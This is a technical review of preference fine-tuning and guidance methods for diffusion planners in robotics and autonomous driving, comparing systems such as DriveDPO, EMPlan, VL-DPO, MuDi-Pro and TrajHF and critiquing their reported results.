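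The training loss adds an imitation anchor of strength $\lambda$ to the Diffusion-DPO loss, whose scaling factor here is β/2:

$$L=L_{\text{Diffusion-DPO}}+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}\left[e_\theta\right].$$

Unlike FKPD's imitation term, the anchor is outside the log-sigmoid, so it keeps its full strength even when the executor already ranks the pairs correctly. It also pulls the executor away from the ideal result and back towards ordinary behaviour. New actions are sampled throughout training, but from frozen models, so they never include the tuned executor's own mistakes.

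An and Zhou also built a version that needs no preference training. While sampling, it adds the difference between the noise predictions of $p_Q$ and $p_B$ to the executor's own prediction. As with TORA, this sum is inexact at intermediate noise levels, so the method makes a small random correction after each denoising step. The correction raised the average score on AntMaze, a set of maze tasks, from 79.2 to 82.4, which suggests that the error is large enough to affect performance.

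These are average D4RL scores over five training runs, where higher is better.

| Tasks | Original planner and executor | Value-trained policy alone | Tuned executor | Combined without tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntMaze, 4 mazes | 81.2 | 81.4 | 85.7 | 82.4 |
| Maze2D, 3 mazes | 159.5 | 158.2 | 167.4 | 168.9 |
| Locomotion, 9 tasks | 83.4 | 88.8 | 84.3 | 84.5 |

The gains on AntMaze come mostly from one large maze, where the score rose from 79.5 to 92.8. Scores on two of the other three mazes rose by less than one point, with standard errors above two. On Maze2D, both versions beat the simpler alternative of sampling 16 actions and carrying out the one the critic scored highest. For locomotion, the robot would do better to ignore the plan and follow the value-trained policy. Preference tuning does not clearly score higher than combining the models without it, but it needs less computation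 at run time.

### Setting β and the anchor

The clearest result is that removing the anchor can ruin a planner. In all six of FKPD's tests without a penalty, performance ended below its starting level. Yuan and colleagues' robot failed all six of its tasks when trained without an imitation term. Their description suggests that this version still used a reference planner. If so, β alone was not enough to preserve the original skill, just as it was not enough for Diffusion-DPO on FKPD's locomotion tasks.

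The best strength for the anchor is much less certain. FKPD varied $\mu$ on one task, opening a door. The success rate was 84% at $\mu=1$, 78% at 0.75 and 77% at 1.25, and the results at 0.75 varied widely between runs. The main experiments used 0.1 on one robot-arm task, 1 on the other five and 2 on locomotion, so a value that works for one robot may not suit another. Changing $\rho$ from 10 to 5,000 moved the success rate by only five points, but β could still matter in Diffusion-DPO. If FKPD's loss is nearly linear, $\rho$ mostly multiplies the whole loss by a constant, and FKPD's optimiser, Adam, largely cancels such changes.

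An and Zhou ran the only direct test of β among these four systems, comparing β = 1, β = 2 and no preference on the nine locomotion tasks, with one training run for each setting. Most scores changed by a point or two, within the 5 to 8 points that they treat as noise. One tuned executor scored 77.9 at β = 2, compared with 92.0 at β = 1 and 93.4 without the preference. They attribute the drop to variation between training runs. This is plausible because the milder preference at β = 2 should not do more damage than the stronger one at β = 1, but a single run cannot confirm it. They did not try values below 1, where the executor would move further from the reference, or repeat the test on the mazes, where tuning helped most.

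Nobody in this group varied β and the anchor together, so there is no evidence on whether a strong anchor makes a low β safe. An and Zhou used the anchor in every run but report no test of its strength. Li and colleagues report neither a value for β nor a test of it. The data the anchor imitates also matters. Yuan and colleagues use the same symbol for the expert recordings and the planner's own rollouts, and training the planner to imitate its rollouts would reinforce some of the stumbles tuning was meant to remove.

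These experiments also measure the original skill only on the task being tuned. Yuan and colleagues, for example, trained a separate planner for each gait and tested it on that gait. A driving planner has to handle many situations, and training it on preference pairs about overtaking cyclists could make it worse at merging, which none of these tests would detect.

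## Preference fine-tuning of driving planners

The best-known DPO results for driving do not come from full diffusion planners. *Drive As You Like* (2025) says DPO is hard to apply to these planners because the probability of a trajectory is intractable and the training could harm the planner's general ability. Its own diffusion planner learns driving styles by reinforcement learning instead. Two other diffusion planners, ReCogDrive and DiffusionDriveV2, also use reinforcement learning.

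The table below introduces two systems, EMPlan and MuDi-Pro. EMPlan, from *Efficient Multi-Modal Planning with Reward-Guided Preference Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (Chen, Wang et al., 2026), learns from good and bad trajectories without pairing them. MuDi-Pro, from *Direct Preference Optimization-Enhanced Multi-Guided Diffusion Model for Traffic Scenario Generation* (Yu, Kim et al., 2025), generates traffic for simulators. The entry for CSN comes from a survey, *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Yang, Wang et al., 2026).

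| System | How it produces trajectories | Source of labels | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| DriveDPO | Chooses from 8,192 fixed trajectories | PDMS and distance from the human's path | DPO, a KL penalty and the first-stage loss |
| EMPlan | Adjusts 256 fixed trajectories and chooses one | Rule-based scores and distance from the human's path | KTO, which needs no pairs, and a reward loss |
| TakeAD | Chooses from 4,096 fixed trajectories and a few control settings | Takeovers by a rule-based expert | Version of SimPO |
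| VL-DPO | Writes out movement tokens | Gemini 2.5 Pro | DPO and imitation |
| CSN | Vision-language-action model | Rankings of several candidates | DPO for rankings and a likelihood term |
| MuDi-Pro | Full diffusion, for simulated traffic | Scores for following traffic rules | DPO on distances between trajectories |
| Planner in *To Route or to Adapt?* | Full diffusion | Human recordings, preferred to faulty samples | DPO and imitation |
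| Production version of the same planner | Full diffusion | People | DPO |

### Rejecting trajectories that look human

DriveDPO chooses from a fixed set of 8,192 candidate trajectories, which Shang and colleagues made by clustering the human driving in NAVSIM's training data. The network takes in camera images and lidar and outputs the most probable candidate.

Before any preference training, the planner learns to match a target distribution that merges two signals. One is the candidate's PDMS. The other is its similarity to the human's path, which is a softmax of $-d_i$, where $d_i$ is the distance between candidate $i$ and that path. The target is a softmax of $0.1\log(\text{similarity})+\log(\text{PDMS})$. Since the softmax undoes the logarithms, this simplifies to

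$$p_i\;\propto\;\mathrm{PDMS}_i\times e^{-0.1\,d_i}.$$

A candidate with a PDMS of zero gets no probability, however close it is to the human's path. Without the logarithm on PDMS, it would get 37% of the probability of an equally close candidate with a perfect score. The penalty for distance is mild. Halving a candidate's PDMS lowers its probability as much as moving it 6.9 units further from the human's path, or about 2.5 metres at each of the eight waypoints if the units are metres and the headings match.

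The second stage is DPO. For each scene, the planner draws 1,024 samples from its own distribution, and the sample with the highest target probability becomes the preferred trajectory. Shang and colleagues reject the sample closest to the human's path among those with a PDMS below 0.3. They don't use the sample with the lowest target probability because the planner only drives its most probable trajectory, so making a wild swerve even less likely usually changes nothing. They also tried rejecting the low-scoring sample closest to the preferred trajectory.

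Under the PDMS formula, a plan that avoids at-fault collisions, stays on the road and passes the time-to-collision test scores at least 5/12, or 0.42. Every trajectory rejected under this threshold therefore fails at least one of those three tests. The pairs contain no examples of a safe plan being rejected in favour of a better one, so the planner can learn little from them about comfort or courtesy.

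| Training | No at-fault collision | Drivable area | Progress | Time-to-collision | PDMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human similarity only | 97.6 | 91.2 | 77.5 | 92.9 | 82.5 |
| PDMS only | 95.3 | 97.3 | 85.9 | 88.7 | 87.2 |
| Both | 97.9 | 97.3 | 84.0 | 93.6 | 88.8 |
| Both, then DPO rejecting the lowest-ranked sample | 98.4 | 97.5 | 83.5 | 94.6 | 89.3 |
| Both, then DPO rejecting an unsafe sample near the preferred one | 98.1 | 98.2 | 84.3 | 94.2 | 89.7 |
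| Both, then DPO rejecting an unsafe sample near the human's path | 98.5 | 98.1 | 84.3 | 94.8 | 90.0 |

Training on PDMS alone gave a lower PDMS than training on both PDMS and human similarity. The planner trained only on PDMS made more progress but had more collisions and near-collisions, which Shang and colleagues attribute to aggressive driving. Merging the signals into one distribution also beat predicting a separate score for each candidate, which reached 87.3.

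DPO added 1.2 points to the merged version. Ordinary pairs account for 0.5 of this and the human-looking rejected examples for the other 0.7. (The paper's text lists gains of 0.9 and 1.2 for the two selection rules over ordinary pairs, but its table shows that these are gains over no DPO.) The car left the road in 1.9% of scenes, down from 2.7%. Progress rose slightly, so the planner did not become safer simply by driving shorter distances.

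How much DPO contributed is a little uncertain. The DPO stage ran for ten epochs after the first 30 and kept the first-stage loss. Shang and colleagues do not report a planner trained for those ten epochs on the first-stage loss alone, so some of the 0.5 points could come from longer training. The comparison between rejection rules doesn't have this problem, and it is the best evidence in the paper that the choice of pairs matters. It also agrees with Yang and colleagues, who call pair construction the central design choice and expect little improvement from pairs that expose no meaningful trade-off.

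All these scores use the measure that produced the labels. On Bench2Drive, a closed-loop test, DriveDPO completed 30.6% of the 220 routes, compared with 30.0% for the best other planner in its comparison, a difference of one or two routes. Its driving score was also higher, at 62.0 compared with 59.9, but its comfort score was 26.8, well below the 46.0 of another planner, VAD. There is no Bench2Drive result for the planner without DPO, so the effect of preference training on closed-loop driving remains unknown.

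At publication, DriveDPO scored 90.0 on NAVSIM, the highest score in its paper's comparison and 1.9 points above DiffusionDrive. In October 2026, *TerraTransfer++* (2026) reported 95.5 for a planner that uses camera images and 95.3 for the next best sensor-based planner, both above the human drivers' 94.8. The TerraTransfer++ planner is trained without preference pairs or human trajectories. It learns to reproduce the plans of another planner, which is trained by self-play in simulation with direct access to the positions of roads and vehicles. On the time-to-collision component, however, the TerraTransfer++ planner scores 92.2, below DriveDPO's 94.8.

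### Learning without pairs

DriveDPO uses only two of its 1,024 samples in each comparison. Chen and colleagues object that strict pairs waste usable trajectories. EMPlan uses Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), a relative of DPO that requires only that each trajectory be labelled desirable or undesirable.

Chen and colleagues first discard all but the quarter of the candidates closest to the human's path. They then give each remaining candidate a reward,

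$$R=0.1\log S_{\mathrm{im}}+0.5\log \mathrm{NC}+0.5\log \mathrm{DAC}+\log\frac{5\,\mathrm{EP}+5\,\mathrm{TTC}+2\,\mathrm{C}}{12},$$

where $S_{\mathrm{im}}$ measures similarity to human driving and the other terms are the components of PDMS. Candidates above −0.6 are desirable and those below −1.0 are undesirable. The rest form a reference group.

These thresholds can place a plan that hits a static object in the desirable group, which Chen and colleagues describe as strictly safe. If such a plan has progress of 0.8 and full marks otherwise, its collision term is 0.5 × log 0.5, or −0.35, and its last term is −0.09. The total before the similarity term is −0.43, so the plan counts as desirable if $S_{\mathrm{im}}$ is above about 0.19.

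For each trajectory, let $r$ be the log ratio of its probability under the tuned and reference planners, and let $z_0$ be the average of $r$ over the reference group. Leaving out the weights for the two groups, the loss is

$$1-\sigma(\beta(r-z_0))\;\text{ if desirable},\qquad 1-\sigma(\beta(z_0-r))\;\text{ if undesirable}.$$

With $\beta=1$ and $z_0=0$, doubling the probability of a desirable trajectory lowers its loss from 0.50 to 0.33. KTO normally estimates the reference point $z_0$ from the model's outputs in general. Chen and colleagues estimate it from only the middle group because many candidate trajectories are unsafe and would distort the average. The method still compares each trajectory with others from the same scene, but it uses a group average instead of a single partner.

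Dropping pairs is harder to justify with a rule-based score than with human labels, because the score can rank every candidate with almost no extra computation. Ranking 256 candidates could supply 32,640 pairs. The objection to pairs therefore applies more to DriveDPO's use of one pair per scene than to pairs in general. Unpaired labels are more useful when only one half of a pair exists, as with the driving before a takeover.

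Fine-tuning with KTO and a second loss, which trains the reward predictions directly, raised EMPlan's PDMS from 88.3 to 89.6. Chen and colleagues added the second loss because, they say, preference training alone is prone to instability and drift. With the original scoring loss as the second loss, the score was 89.0. They did not test the added loss without KTO, or KTO against DPO, so the experiment cannot show that unpaired labels work better than paired ones. Their main results table leaves out DriveDPO, which scored higher, at 90.0, but uses lidar as well as cameras and has a different image network.

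Most of EMPlan's performance comes from its architecture. Letting the network adjust the 256 fixed trajectories raised PDMS from 81.6 to 87.8, nearly five times the gain from fine-tuning. The small set also makes the planner fast, at 21 milliseconds per plan.

### Labels from a vision-language model

VL-DPO, from researchers at Waymo and Carnegie Mellon University, uses Gemini 2.5 Pro instead of rule-based scores to choose between trajectories. Xu, Jerfel and colleagues gave Gemini five panoramic camera views covering the last four seconds, the car's speed and route, and 12 top-down drawings, each showing one trajectory sampled from the planner. They prompted it to describe the road, list the important objects, predict how they will move, name the risks, recommend a manoeuvre and then pick a trajectory. DPO treats this trajectory as preferred to each of the other 11. Gemini is needed only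 to make the dataset, so it does not slow down the planner while the car is driving.

The trajectories it picked averaged an RFS of 7.30, only slightly better than the 7.23 for the planner's most likely trajectories. A random pick from the 12 would average 7.08. Displacement error improved more clearly, from 3.19 to 2.95 metres. Xu, Jerfel and colleagues attribute the difference to the trust regions in RFS, since moving closer to a rated trajectory doesn't raise the score once the plan is inside that trajectory's region.

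The next table shows the results of training on these choices. In it, RFS is measured on the most central of the planner's 12 trajectories, and displacement error is the average distance from the trajectory that human raters scored highest.

| Training | RFS | Displacement error |
|---|---|---|
| Original planner | 7.29 | 3.11 m |
| DPO with Gemini's labels | 7.44 | 3.79 m |
| Imitating the top-rated trajectory | 7.84 | 3.08 m |
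| Imitation and DPO with human labels | 8.01 | 2.67 m |
| Imitation and DPO with Gemini's labels | 8.16 | 2.88 m |

The paper gives the original planner's error as 3.11 metres in one table and 3.20 metres in another. Its headline 10% reduction is based on 3.20 metres. The reduction is 7.6% if 3.11 metres is used instead.

DPO alone was a poor trade-off, raising RFS by 0.15 points but adding almost 70 centimetres of error. Imitation produced about 63% of the total RFS gain, and it relied on human ratings to identify the best trajectory in each scene. VL-DPO therefore shows that a vision-language model's labels were useful in addition to human ratings, but it doesn't show that the model can replace human raters.

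The more surprising result is that Gemini's labels beat human labels on RFS, by 0.15 points. Xu, Jerfel and colleagues suggest that the 11 comparisons per scene are more varied and informative than the three available from human ratings, which can also be noisy. This is possible, but the two versions differ in several ways at once:

- Gemini made the choices in one and people made them in the other.
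- One has 11 pairs per scene and the other has three.
- Gemini's pairs contain the planner's own samples, while Waymo's rating procedure used trajectories from a separate prediction model.
- The human-labelled version had already imitated the top-rated trajectory, so its pairs repeat some of the same information.

The difference in the number of pairs also overstates the difference in information. Every pair has equal weight at the start of training, so the 11 pairs push up the selected trajectory and push down each of the others by an eleventh as much. The three human pairs push up the best trajectory, push down the worst and leave the middle one alone, because it is preferred in one pair and rejected in another. The 11 pairs are not independent judgements, though the additional rejected samples may still help by covering more of the planner's mistakes.

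Three simple controls would separate these explanations, but Xu, Jerfel and colleagues report none of them. Training on only three of Gemini's 11 pairs would test the effect of the number of pairs. Asking people to choose from the same 12 trajectories would test the effect of using Gemini as the judge. Choosing from the 12 at random would show how much the judgement matters.

The advantage may also be small compared with chance variation. The validation set has 479 scenes. If the per-scene difference between the two planners' scores had a standard deviation of 2 points, the average difference would have a standard error of 0.09, and a gap of 0.15 would not be conclusive. Human labels also gave the lower displacement error, as expected, because that error is measured from the trajectory they mark as preferred.

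Another experiment used Gemini without DPO. Gemini named a manoeuvre, such as a lane change or a stop, which the planner received as an extra input. Combined with imitation, this reached an RFS of 8.06 and an error of 2.72 metres. Gemini's information about the scene was therefore useful in more than one form, though this version requires running Gemini while the car is driving.

### DPO on full diffusion models

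MuDi-Pro uses a full diffusion model, but it generates the movements of simulated traffic instead of planning for a real car. A developer might ask it for traffic that avoids collisions, stays on the road or keeps to a target speed. The usual way to impose such rules is guided sampling, which nudges the trajectory after each denoising step to reduce a penalty, but strong nudges can produce unrealistic movements.

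Yu and colleagues use DPO to make the model need less correction. They generate two samples for the same scene and prefer the one with the better guidance score. No person labels anything. The loss resembles Diffusion-DPO, but it does not measure denoising errors at a random noise level. Both the tuned and the reference model generate complete new trajectories, and the program measures their distance $E$ from the labelled ones:

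$$L=-\log\sigma\left(-\beta\left[(E^w_\theta-E^w_{\mathrm{ref}})-(E^l_\theta-E^l_{\mathrm{ref}})\right]\right).$$

One new sample is a rough substitute for a probability. Suppose the vehicle goes first at a junction in the preferred trajectory and in half of the model's samples. If the vehicle yields in the new sample, the distance from the preferred trajectory is large, even though the model is quite likely to generate a similar trajectory. The loss may therefore favour models that always produce the same manoeuvre.

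Tuning with rules against collisions and leaving the road cut vehicle collisions from 0.20% to 0.03% and road departures from 2.12% to 1.73%. It did not change realism, which Yu and colleagues measure by acceleration and jerk. When they added a target speed, collisions and road departures fell by similar amounts, but the realism score worsened from 3.4 to 3.8 (lower is better). DPO therefore did not remove the conflict between obeying several rules and moving naturally.

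Those comparisons gave the model information about the recorded future, which a planner would never have. Without that information, the improvement under the two safety rules was larger, with collisions falling from 2.76% to 0.03%. Some of this improvement may not be due to DPO, because the paper is inconsistent about whether the untuned model already had an extra layer that gives the network the rules that apply. The paper's evidence for diversity is also weak, because it measures how far samples lie from the recorded path, and that distance would be large even if every sample made the same unusual choice.

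*To Route or to Adapt?* applies DPO to a full diffusion planner for a real vehicle. The researchers, from the University of Tokyo, TIER IV and Huawei, had earlier tuned the planner directly on a reward, but the tuned planner drove uncomfortably. They used its faulty samples as the rejected trajectories and recordings of human driving as the preferred ones. A filter kept a pair only if the recording passed six tests of careful driving and the sample broke at least one rule for careful driving, safety or comfort. This left 9,553 pairs, and the final version used 1,500 of them.

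The training loss is a weighted average of the DPO loss and the squared distance from the human recording, with weight $w$ on the distance. With $w=0$, the planner's mean speed rose from 4 metres per second to 46.6, or 167 km/h, and it failed every safety and comfort check in all 500 test scenes. With $w=0.1$, it broke a comfort limit in 53% of scenes. With $w$ at 0.5 or above, this fell to between 0 and 13%, depending on the other settings.

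The selected version, with $w=0.5$, had no comfort violations, compared with violations in 79.8% to 88% of scenes for the reward-tuned versions and 0.8% (four out of 500) for the planner before any fine-tuning. The researchers chose this version as the best of 29 configurations, and results varied by up to 30 percentage points between random seeds. They do not report a version trained only to imitate, so the contribution of the preference pairs is unclear.

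The planner shows little sign of having learned to pass the tests of careful driving that the filter used to select preferred trajectories. After tuning, it failed at least one test in every scene, compared with 97.2% of scenes before. Almost every version of the planner does badly on these tests, so one of the tests may be unsuited to the planner's output.

The pairs also contained almost no traffic. None of the 400 sampled scenes had another active vehicle nearby. To test dangerous situations, the researchers inserted an artificial vehicle that cut in front of the car, moved out of its lane or braked hard ahead of it. The next table shows the percentage of plans that led to a collision.

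| Planner | Cutting in | Moving out | Braking ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 17.0 | 0.2 | 48.0 |
| Tuned on a reward | 39.8 | 4.5 | 67.0 |
| DPO and imitation | 18.5 | 1.0 | 53.5 |
| The same, with 500 dangerous pairs added | 17.1 | 0.0 | 51.1 |

DPO harmed the planner much less than reward tuning did, but it did not make the planner safer than it was before fine-tuning. In each added pair, the preferred plan was a calculated response, such as braking to stop five metres behind the other vehicle, and the rejected plan collided or came close. Adding these pairs recovered most of the lost safety when a vehicle cut in, but less than half of it when a vehicle ahead braked.

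A production version of the same planner was trained on human-labelled pairs over three months. It is the only full diffusion planner in the first table with human preference labels. In simulation it broke a comfort limit in 0.4% of scenes, which was two fewer scenes than the original planner. The paper lists it as validated on a real vehicle in April 2026 but gives no comfort or safety figures from that drive.

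## Learned rewards and unchanged weights as alternatives

DPO builds a preference into the planner's weights without a separate reward model. One alternative is to learn a reward from the preferences, then use reinforcement learning to train the planner to score higher on it. Another is to leave the weights unchanged and apply the preference whenever the planner generates a trajectory.

In theory, these methods can all target the same distribution. With a KL penalty, the best planner's probabilities are proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$. DPO and reinforcement learning both train a planner towards this distribution, while guidance during sampling approximates it without changing the planner's weights. In practice, the methods differ in the data and computation they need, how easy it is to check what they optimise, and how much work it takes to change the preference later.

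### FDPP: learning a reward from pairs

*FDPP* tunes diffusion policies for simulated robots. The imitation-trained policy first runs in simulation to produce a pool of states. A person compares random pairs from this pool and marks the better state or a tie. A network then learns a score $\hat r(s)$ for each state by fitting the Bradley-Terry model to 1,024 labelled pairs. A plan's reward is the sum of the scores of the states it leads to.

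The last step is reinforcement learning with PPO, a widely used algorithm that makes high-reward plans more probable in small steps. PPO needs to know how probable a plan is, so FDPP uses the probabilities of the separate denoising steps, as D3PO does. The aim is to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j}\hat r(s_{t+j})-\alpha\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi_\theta(x_{k-1}\mid x_k,c)\,\Vert\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_{k-1}\mid x_k,c)\right)\right],$$

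where $\alpha$ plays the part of β. (The published equation adds the KL term, which would reward drifting away from the original policy, so the sign is presumably a mistake.)

The experiments used two tasks. In Push-T, a robot pushes a T-shaped block onto a target, and the new preference is to stay out of one part of the workspace. In the other task, a robot arm stacks one block on another, and the preference is either to centre the top block or to line it up with the bottom one.

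| Preference | Measure | Before | After | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid the forbidden area | Runs that avoid it | 0% | 100% | 98% → 90% |
| Centre the blocks | Final offset | 3.91 cm | 0.94 cm | 88% → 92% |
| Line up the blocks | Final angle between them | 33.0° | 21.2° | 88% → 96% |

The paper describes the Push-T measure as the share of runs that enter the area, but the figures make sense only as the share that avoid it. Avoiding the area required a longer route, and the average run grew from 58 steps to 120. A large KL weight $\alpha$ left the policy almost unchanged, while a very small one sharply reduced task success.

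A separate reward model is easier to inspect than a tuned planner. FDPP plots the Push-T reward as a map of the workspace. The reward penalises the forbidden area, as intended, but it also encourages the robot to move to the opposite side, and it is close to zero in places the original policy never visited. A designer could notice both problems before tuning the planner. DPO's implicit reward can also score trajectories, but computing it requires denoising errors from two networks, and its accuracy on new data has to be checked separately.

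These preferences were easy to learn because a designer could have written each of them as a formula, and the stacking labels compared measured offsets and angles. Labels on single states also cannot show whether a robot hesitated before reaching them. The results show that a learned reward can recover a simple measure, but not that it can capture a preference that is hard to put into words.

### Rewards for driving styles

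Li, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Finetuning Generative Trajectory Model with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tuned a diffusion planner for driving with TrajHF. Despite the title, TrajHF has no learned reward model. Human feedback determines which recordings count as examples of a driving style. The researchers used driver takeovers, sorted into classes such as "too aggressive" and "too conservative", to help find scenes where style matters. They then used rules to select the frames in which the driver changed speed or direction, and people checked a random sample.

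This produced 4,489 clips of aggressive driving. The paper presents TrajHF as a way to personalise driving, but its experiments tune the model only to this style and do not distinguish between individual drivers.

For each scene, the planner generates eight trajectories. The reward is the negative of a trajectory's distance from the recorded aggressive path, with equal weight on the average distance and the distance at the final position. GRPO, a relative of PPO, subtracts the average of the eight rewards from each reward and divides by their standard deviation. Training then makes trajectories with above-average rewards more probable. An extra loss keeps trajectories sampled from the reference planner likely, which amounts to a forward KL penalty. Generating eight trajectories with ten denoising steps each takes 80 network evaluations per scene, while a Diffusion-DPO step takes four per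 pair.

Five annotators compared the tuned and untuned planners on 199 clips without knowing which was which. They judged TrajHF's trajectory to match the aggressive style at least as well as the untuned planner's in 75% of cases. A planner that only imitated the same recordings reached 65%. This ten-point advantage over imitation is more informative than the 75%, because ties count in favour of the tuned planner and the researchers picked clips on which the untuned planner was far from the desired style.

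TrajHF also reduced the variety among its samples. On the aggressive test clips, the average distance between the samples and the recorded path fell from 1.49 to 1.12 metres, but the closest sample's distance rose from 0.77 to 0.88 metres. The reward encourages this because it penalises every departure from one recorded path, including good alternatives. Raising the weight of the extra loss from 0.001 to 0.1 preserved the original variety and still gave 85% of the reduction in average distance. The annotators rated only the version with the lower weight.

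The paper's headline NAVSIM score of 94.0 comes from a separate experiment. The planner in that experiment chose from 100 samples per scene and did not use the company's recordings for pretraining, so the score is not evidence for tuning on human feedback.

M-Diffusion Planner, from *Drive As You Like*, needs no style labels at all. Its designers wrote a reward for each style $s$:

$$R_s=\sum_{i=1}^{4} b_{s,i}\,f_i(m_i).$$

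Here $m_1$ to $m_4$ are the trajectory's mean speed, acceleration, jerk and following distance. The function $f_i$ rescales each measure, and $b_{s,i}$ is that measure's weight in style $s$. All styles share one network, but each has its own output layer, which is the only part that reinforcement learning changes. Users can therefore switch styles without retraining, and a language model maps requests such as "I am running late for work" to a style.

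The planner also uses GRPO, but estimates a trajectory's probability by fitting a Gaussian to a set of samples. This estimate is crude when half the samples pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, because the fitted Gaussian peaks between the two groups.

The next table compares the styles. The collision figures come from 2,000 eight-second open-loop scenes. The last two columns give closed-loop scores, with traffic that does not react to the car, on two test sets from nuPlan, a driving simulator benchmark.

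| Style | Mean speed | Jerk | Collisions | Val14 | Test14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 10.6 m/s | 2.66 m/s³ | 0.85% | 88.7 | 87.2 |
| Aggressive | 12.5 m/s | 2.43 m/s³ | 1.20% | 82.6 | 74.3 |
| Conservative | 9.6 m/s | 2.58 m/s³ | 0.90% | 85.5 | 76.0 |
| Comfortable | 11.0 m/s | 1.85 m/s³ | 1.10% | 88.7 | 81.3 |

The styles differ as intended. The aggressive version collided in 24 scenes and the untuned one in 17, but this difference could be due to chance. The drop in closed-loop scores is clearer, and even the conservative version lost 11 points on Test14.

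A reward that is easy to understand can still make a planner drive worse. In another experiment, a reward for low speed and gentle acceleration reduced average speed by 7% after three passes through the data, while the closed-loop score fell from 93.3 to 91.4. After 20 passes, speed had fallen by 19% and the score had dropped to 62.1. A broader reward that included safety and efficiency reduced speed by less than 2% in 20 passes and still lowered the score to 78.6. Stopping early with the simple reward therefore produced more of the desired driving style with a smaller drop in score. Planners tuned by reinforcement learning can also exploit flaws in how they are scored, which makes such checks more important.

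*Driving Like Yourself* (2026) fine-tunes planners with learned reward models of driving style. *Drive My Way* (2026) computes a vector from a driver's profile, feeds it to a vision-language-action model, and then applies reinforcement learning.

### Fitting a small vector to each user

A vector can also represent the whole preference, leaving the planner's weights unchanged. Ng, Chen and colleagues call such vectors preference latent embeddings in *Latent Embedding Adaptation for Human Preference Alignment in Diffusion Planners*. Their planner learns from recordings without rewards and takes an extra input $z$ of 16 numbers. In training, $z$ summarises the longer trajectory from which each segment comes, with part of that trajectory masked so that $z$ does not reveal the answer. Similar trajectories get similar vectors.

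To adapt to a user, the method freezes the planner and searches for two vectors, $z_w$ for preferred segments and $z_l$ for rejected ones. It chooses them to minimise the ordinary denoising errors:

$$\lVert\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x^w_k,k,z_w)\rVert^2+\lVert\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x^l_k,k,z_l)\rVert^2.$$

The labels only sort segments into two groups, and it makes no difference which preferred segment beat which rejected one. In effect, the method imitates the preferred group, but with so few adjustable numbers that it has little room to overfit. To generate a plan, it starts from the noise prediction

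$$\epsilon_\theta(x_k,k,z_w)+u\left[\epsilon_\theta(x_k,k,z_w)-\epsilon_\theta(x_k,k,z_l)\right]$$

and strengthens the effect by moving further away from the prediction without any vector. The rejected segments contribute little. At the best setting, $u=0.02$, using them improved scores by 1 to 3%.

Each user needs only 32 stored numbers, and fitting one user's vectors cannot affect anyone else's planner. But each denoising step needs three noise predictions instead of one. The vectors also select from what the planner has already learned, so if the recordings contain no driver who gives cyclists two metres of room, a new vector is unlikely to produce that behaviour.

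Ng and colleagues tested the method on three people, who each labelled 100 pairs of movements by a simulated walking robot. One preferred an upright body with a bent front knee, and another preferred gentle hopping. When asked which generated movements best matched their descriptions, the three participants gave the vast majority of their votes to those produced with the fitted vectors over those from the two strongest baselines. This is encouraging, but three people are too few to show how well the method would work for others.

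### Guidance at sampling time

Guidance uses a separate model to nudge the trajectory during denoising. Since the noise prediction follows the gradient of the log probability, multiplying the reference planner's probabilities by $e^{r/\beta}$ changes the prediction to

$$\hat\epsilon=\epsilon_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_k,k,c)-\frac{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_k}}{\beta}\,\nabla_{x_k}r(x_k,c).$$

*Simple Hierarchical Planning with Diffusion* (2024) explains that the original Diffuser planner is not tied to any task because a separate guidance function supplies the reward. An operator can replace that function or adjust its strength without changing the planner.

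As with TORA, the formula is only approximate at intermediate noise levels. Computing the gradient at every step also slows down a planner that has to run in real time.

**Adjustable attributes.** For *AlignDiff*, Dong, Yuan and colleagues (2023) asked crd workers to compare simulated robots' movements on attributes such as speed, stride and how human they looked. A model trained on these comparisons scores each attribute from 0 to 1, and the planner learns to generate trajectories with given scores. A user can then ask for a long stride and moderate speed, leave the other attributes unspecified, and change the request at any time. The attribute model also picks the sample that best fits the request. New combinations of attributes need no further labels, but a new attribute would require more comparisons and further training of the planner.

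**Guidance from a DPO-tuned model.** DPO and guidance can also work together. Jiang and colleagues kept both the original image model and a DPO-tuned copy, and combined their predictions:

$$\hat\epsilon=\epsilon_{\mathrm{ref}}+w\left(\epsilon_{\mathrm{DPO}}-\epsilon_{\mathrm{ref}}\right).$$

For finished outputs, this is equivalent to changing β to $\beta/w$ after training. A briefly tuned model with a large $w$ can replace a long tuning run, which reduces overfitting. In the experiments, this gave higher rewards and more varied images than plain Diffusion-DPO. A planner could use the same formula, but it would have to run two networks. The experiments covered only images.

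**Ranked objectives.** Guidance can come from sources other than preference labels. *PPGuide* (2026) steers diffusion policies with a model that predicts performance. Jia and How (2026), in *Steering Generative Robot Policies with Lexicographic Preferences*, use hand-written costs in a strict order of priority. For example, a delivery robot should keep off the lawn unless that means climbing a kerb it cannot manage. If the costs were combined in a weighted sum, the robot would attempt the kerb to avoid a long enough stretch of lawn.

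The method follows the gradient of the lower-priority cost and adds just enough of the higher-priority gradient to stop the higher-priority cost from rising, at least for small steps. It then filters the finished samples in the same order of priority. In one delivery, the distance driven on grass fell from 28.3 metres to zero. A learned preference score could in principle serve as the lower-priority cost, with a hand-written safety cost above it.

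### Direct comparisons with DPO

Ng and colleagues come closest to a matched comparison, using the same labels for every method. They tuned a diffusion planner with DPO at β = 5,000, once changing all its weights and once changing only a small set of added weights. They also trained a reward model on the labels and used it for guidance. They tested the methods on six datasets of simulated walking and running robots, with 10 to 100 pairs labelled by task return.

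DPO outperformed learned-reward guidance on some datasets and did worse on others. With fewer than 50 pairs, both often performed worse than the untuned planner. The fitted vectors did better than either, even with ten pairs, but their planner had different pretraining, so the advantage may not come from the adaptation method alone. DPO's performance declined after about 5,000 updates and deteriorated rapidly after 30,000, while guidance and the fitted vectors stayed fairly stable. The paper reports only one value of β and describes no imitation term, which might have slowed the decline.

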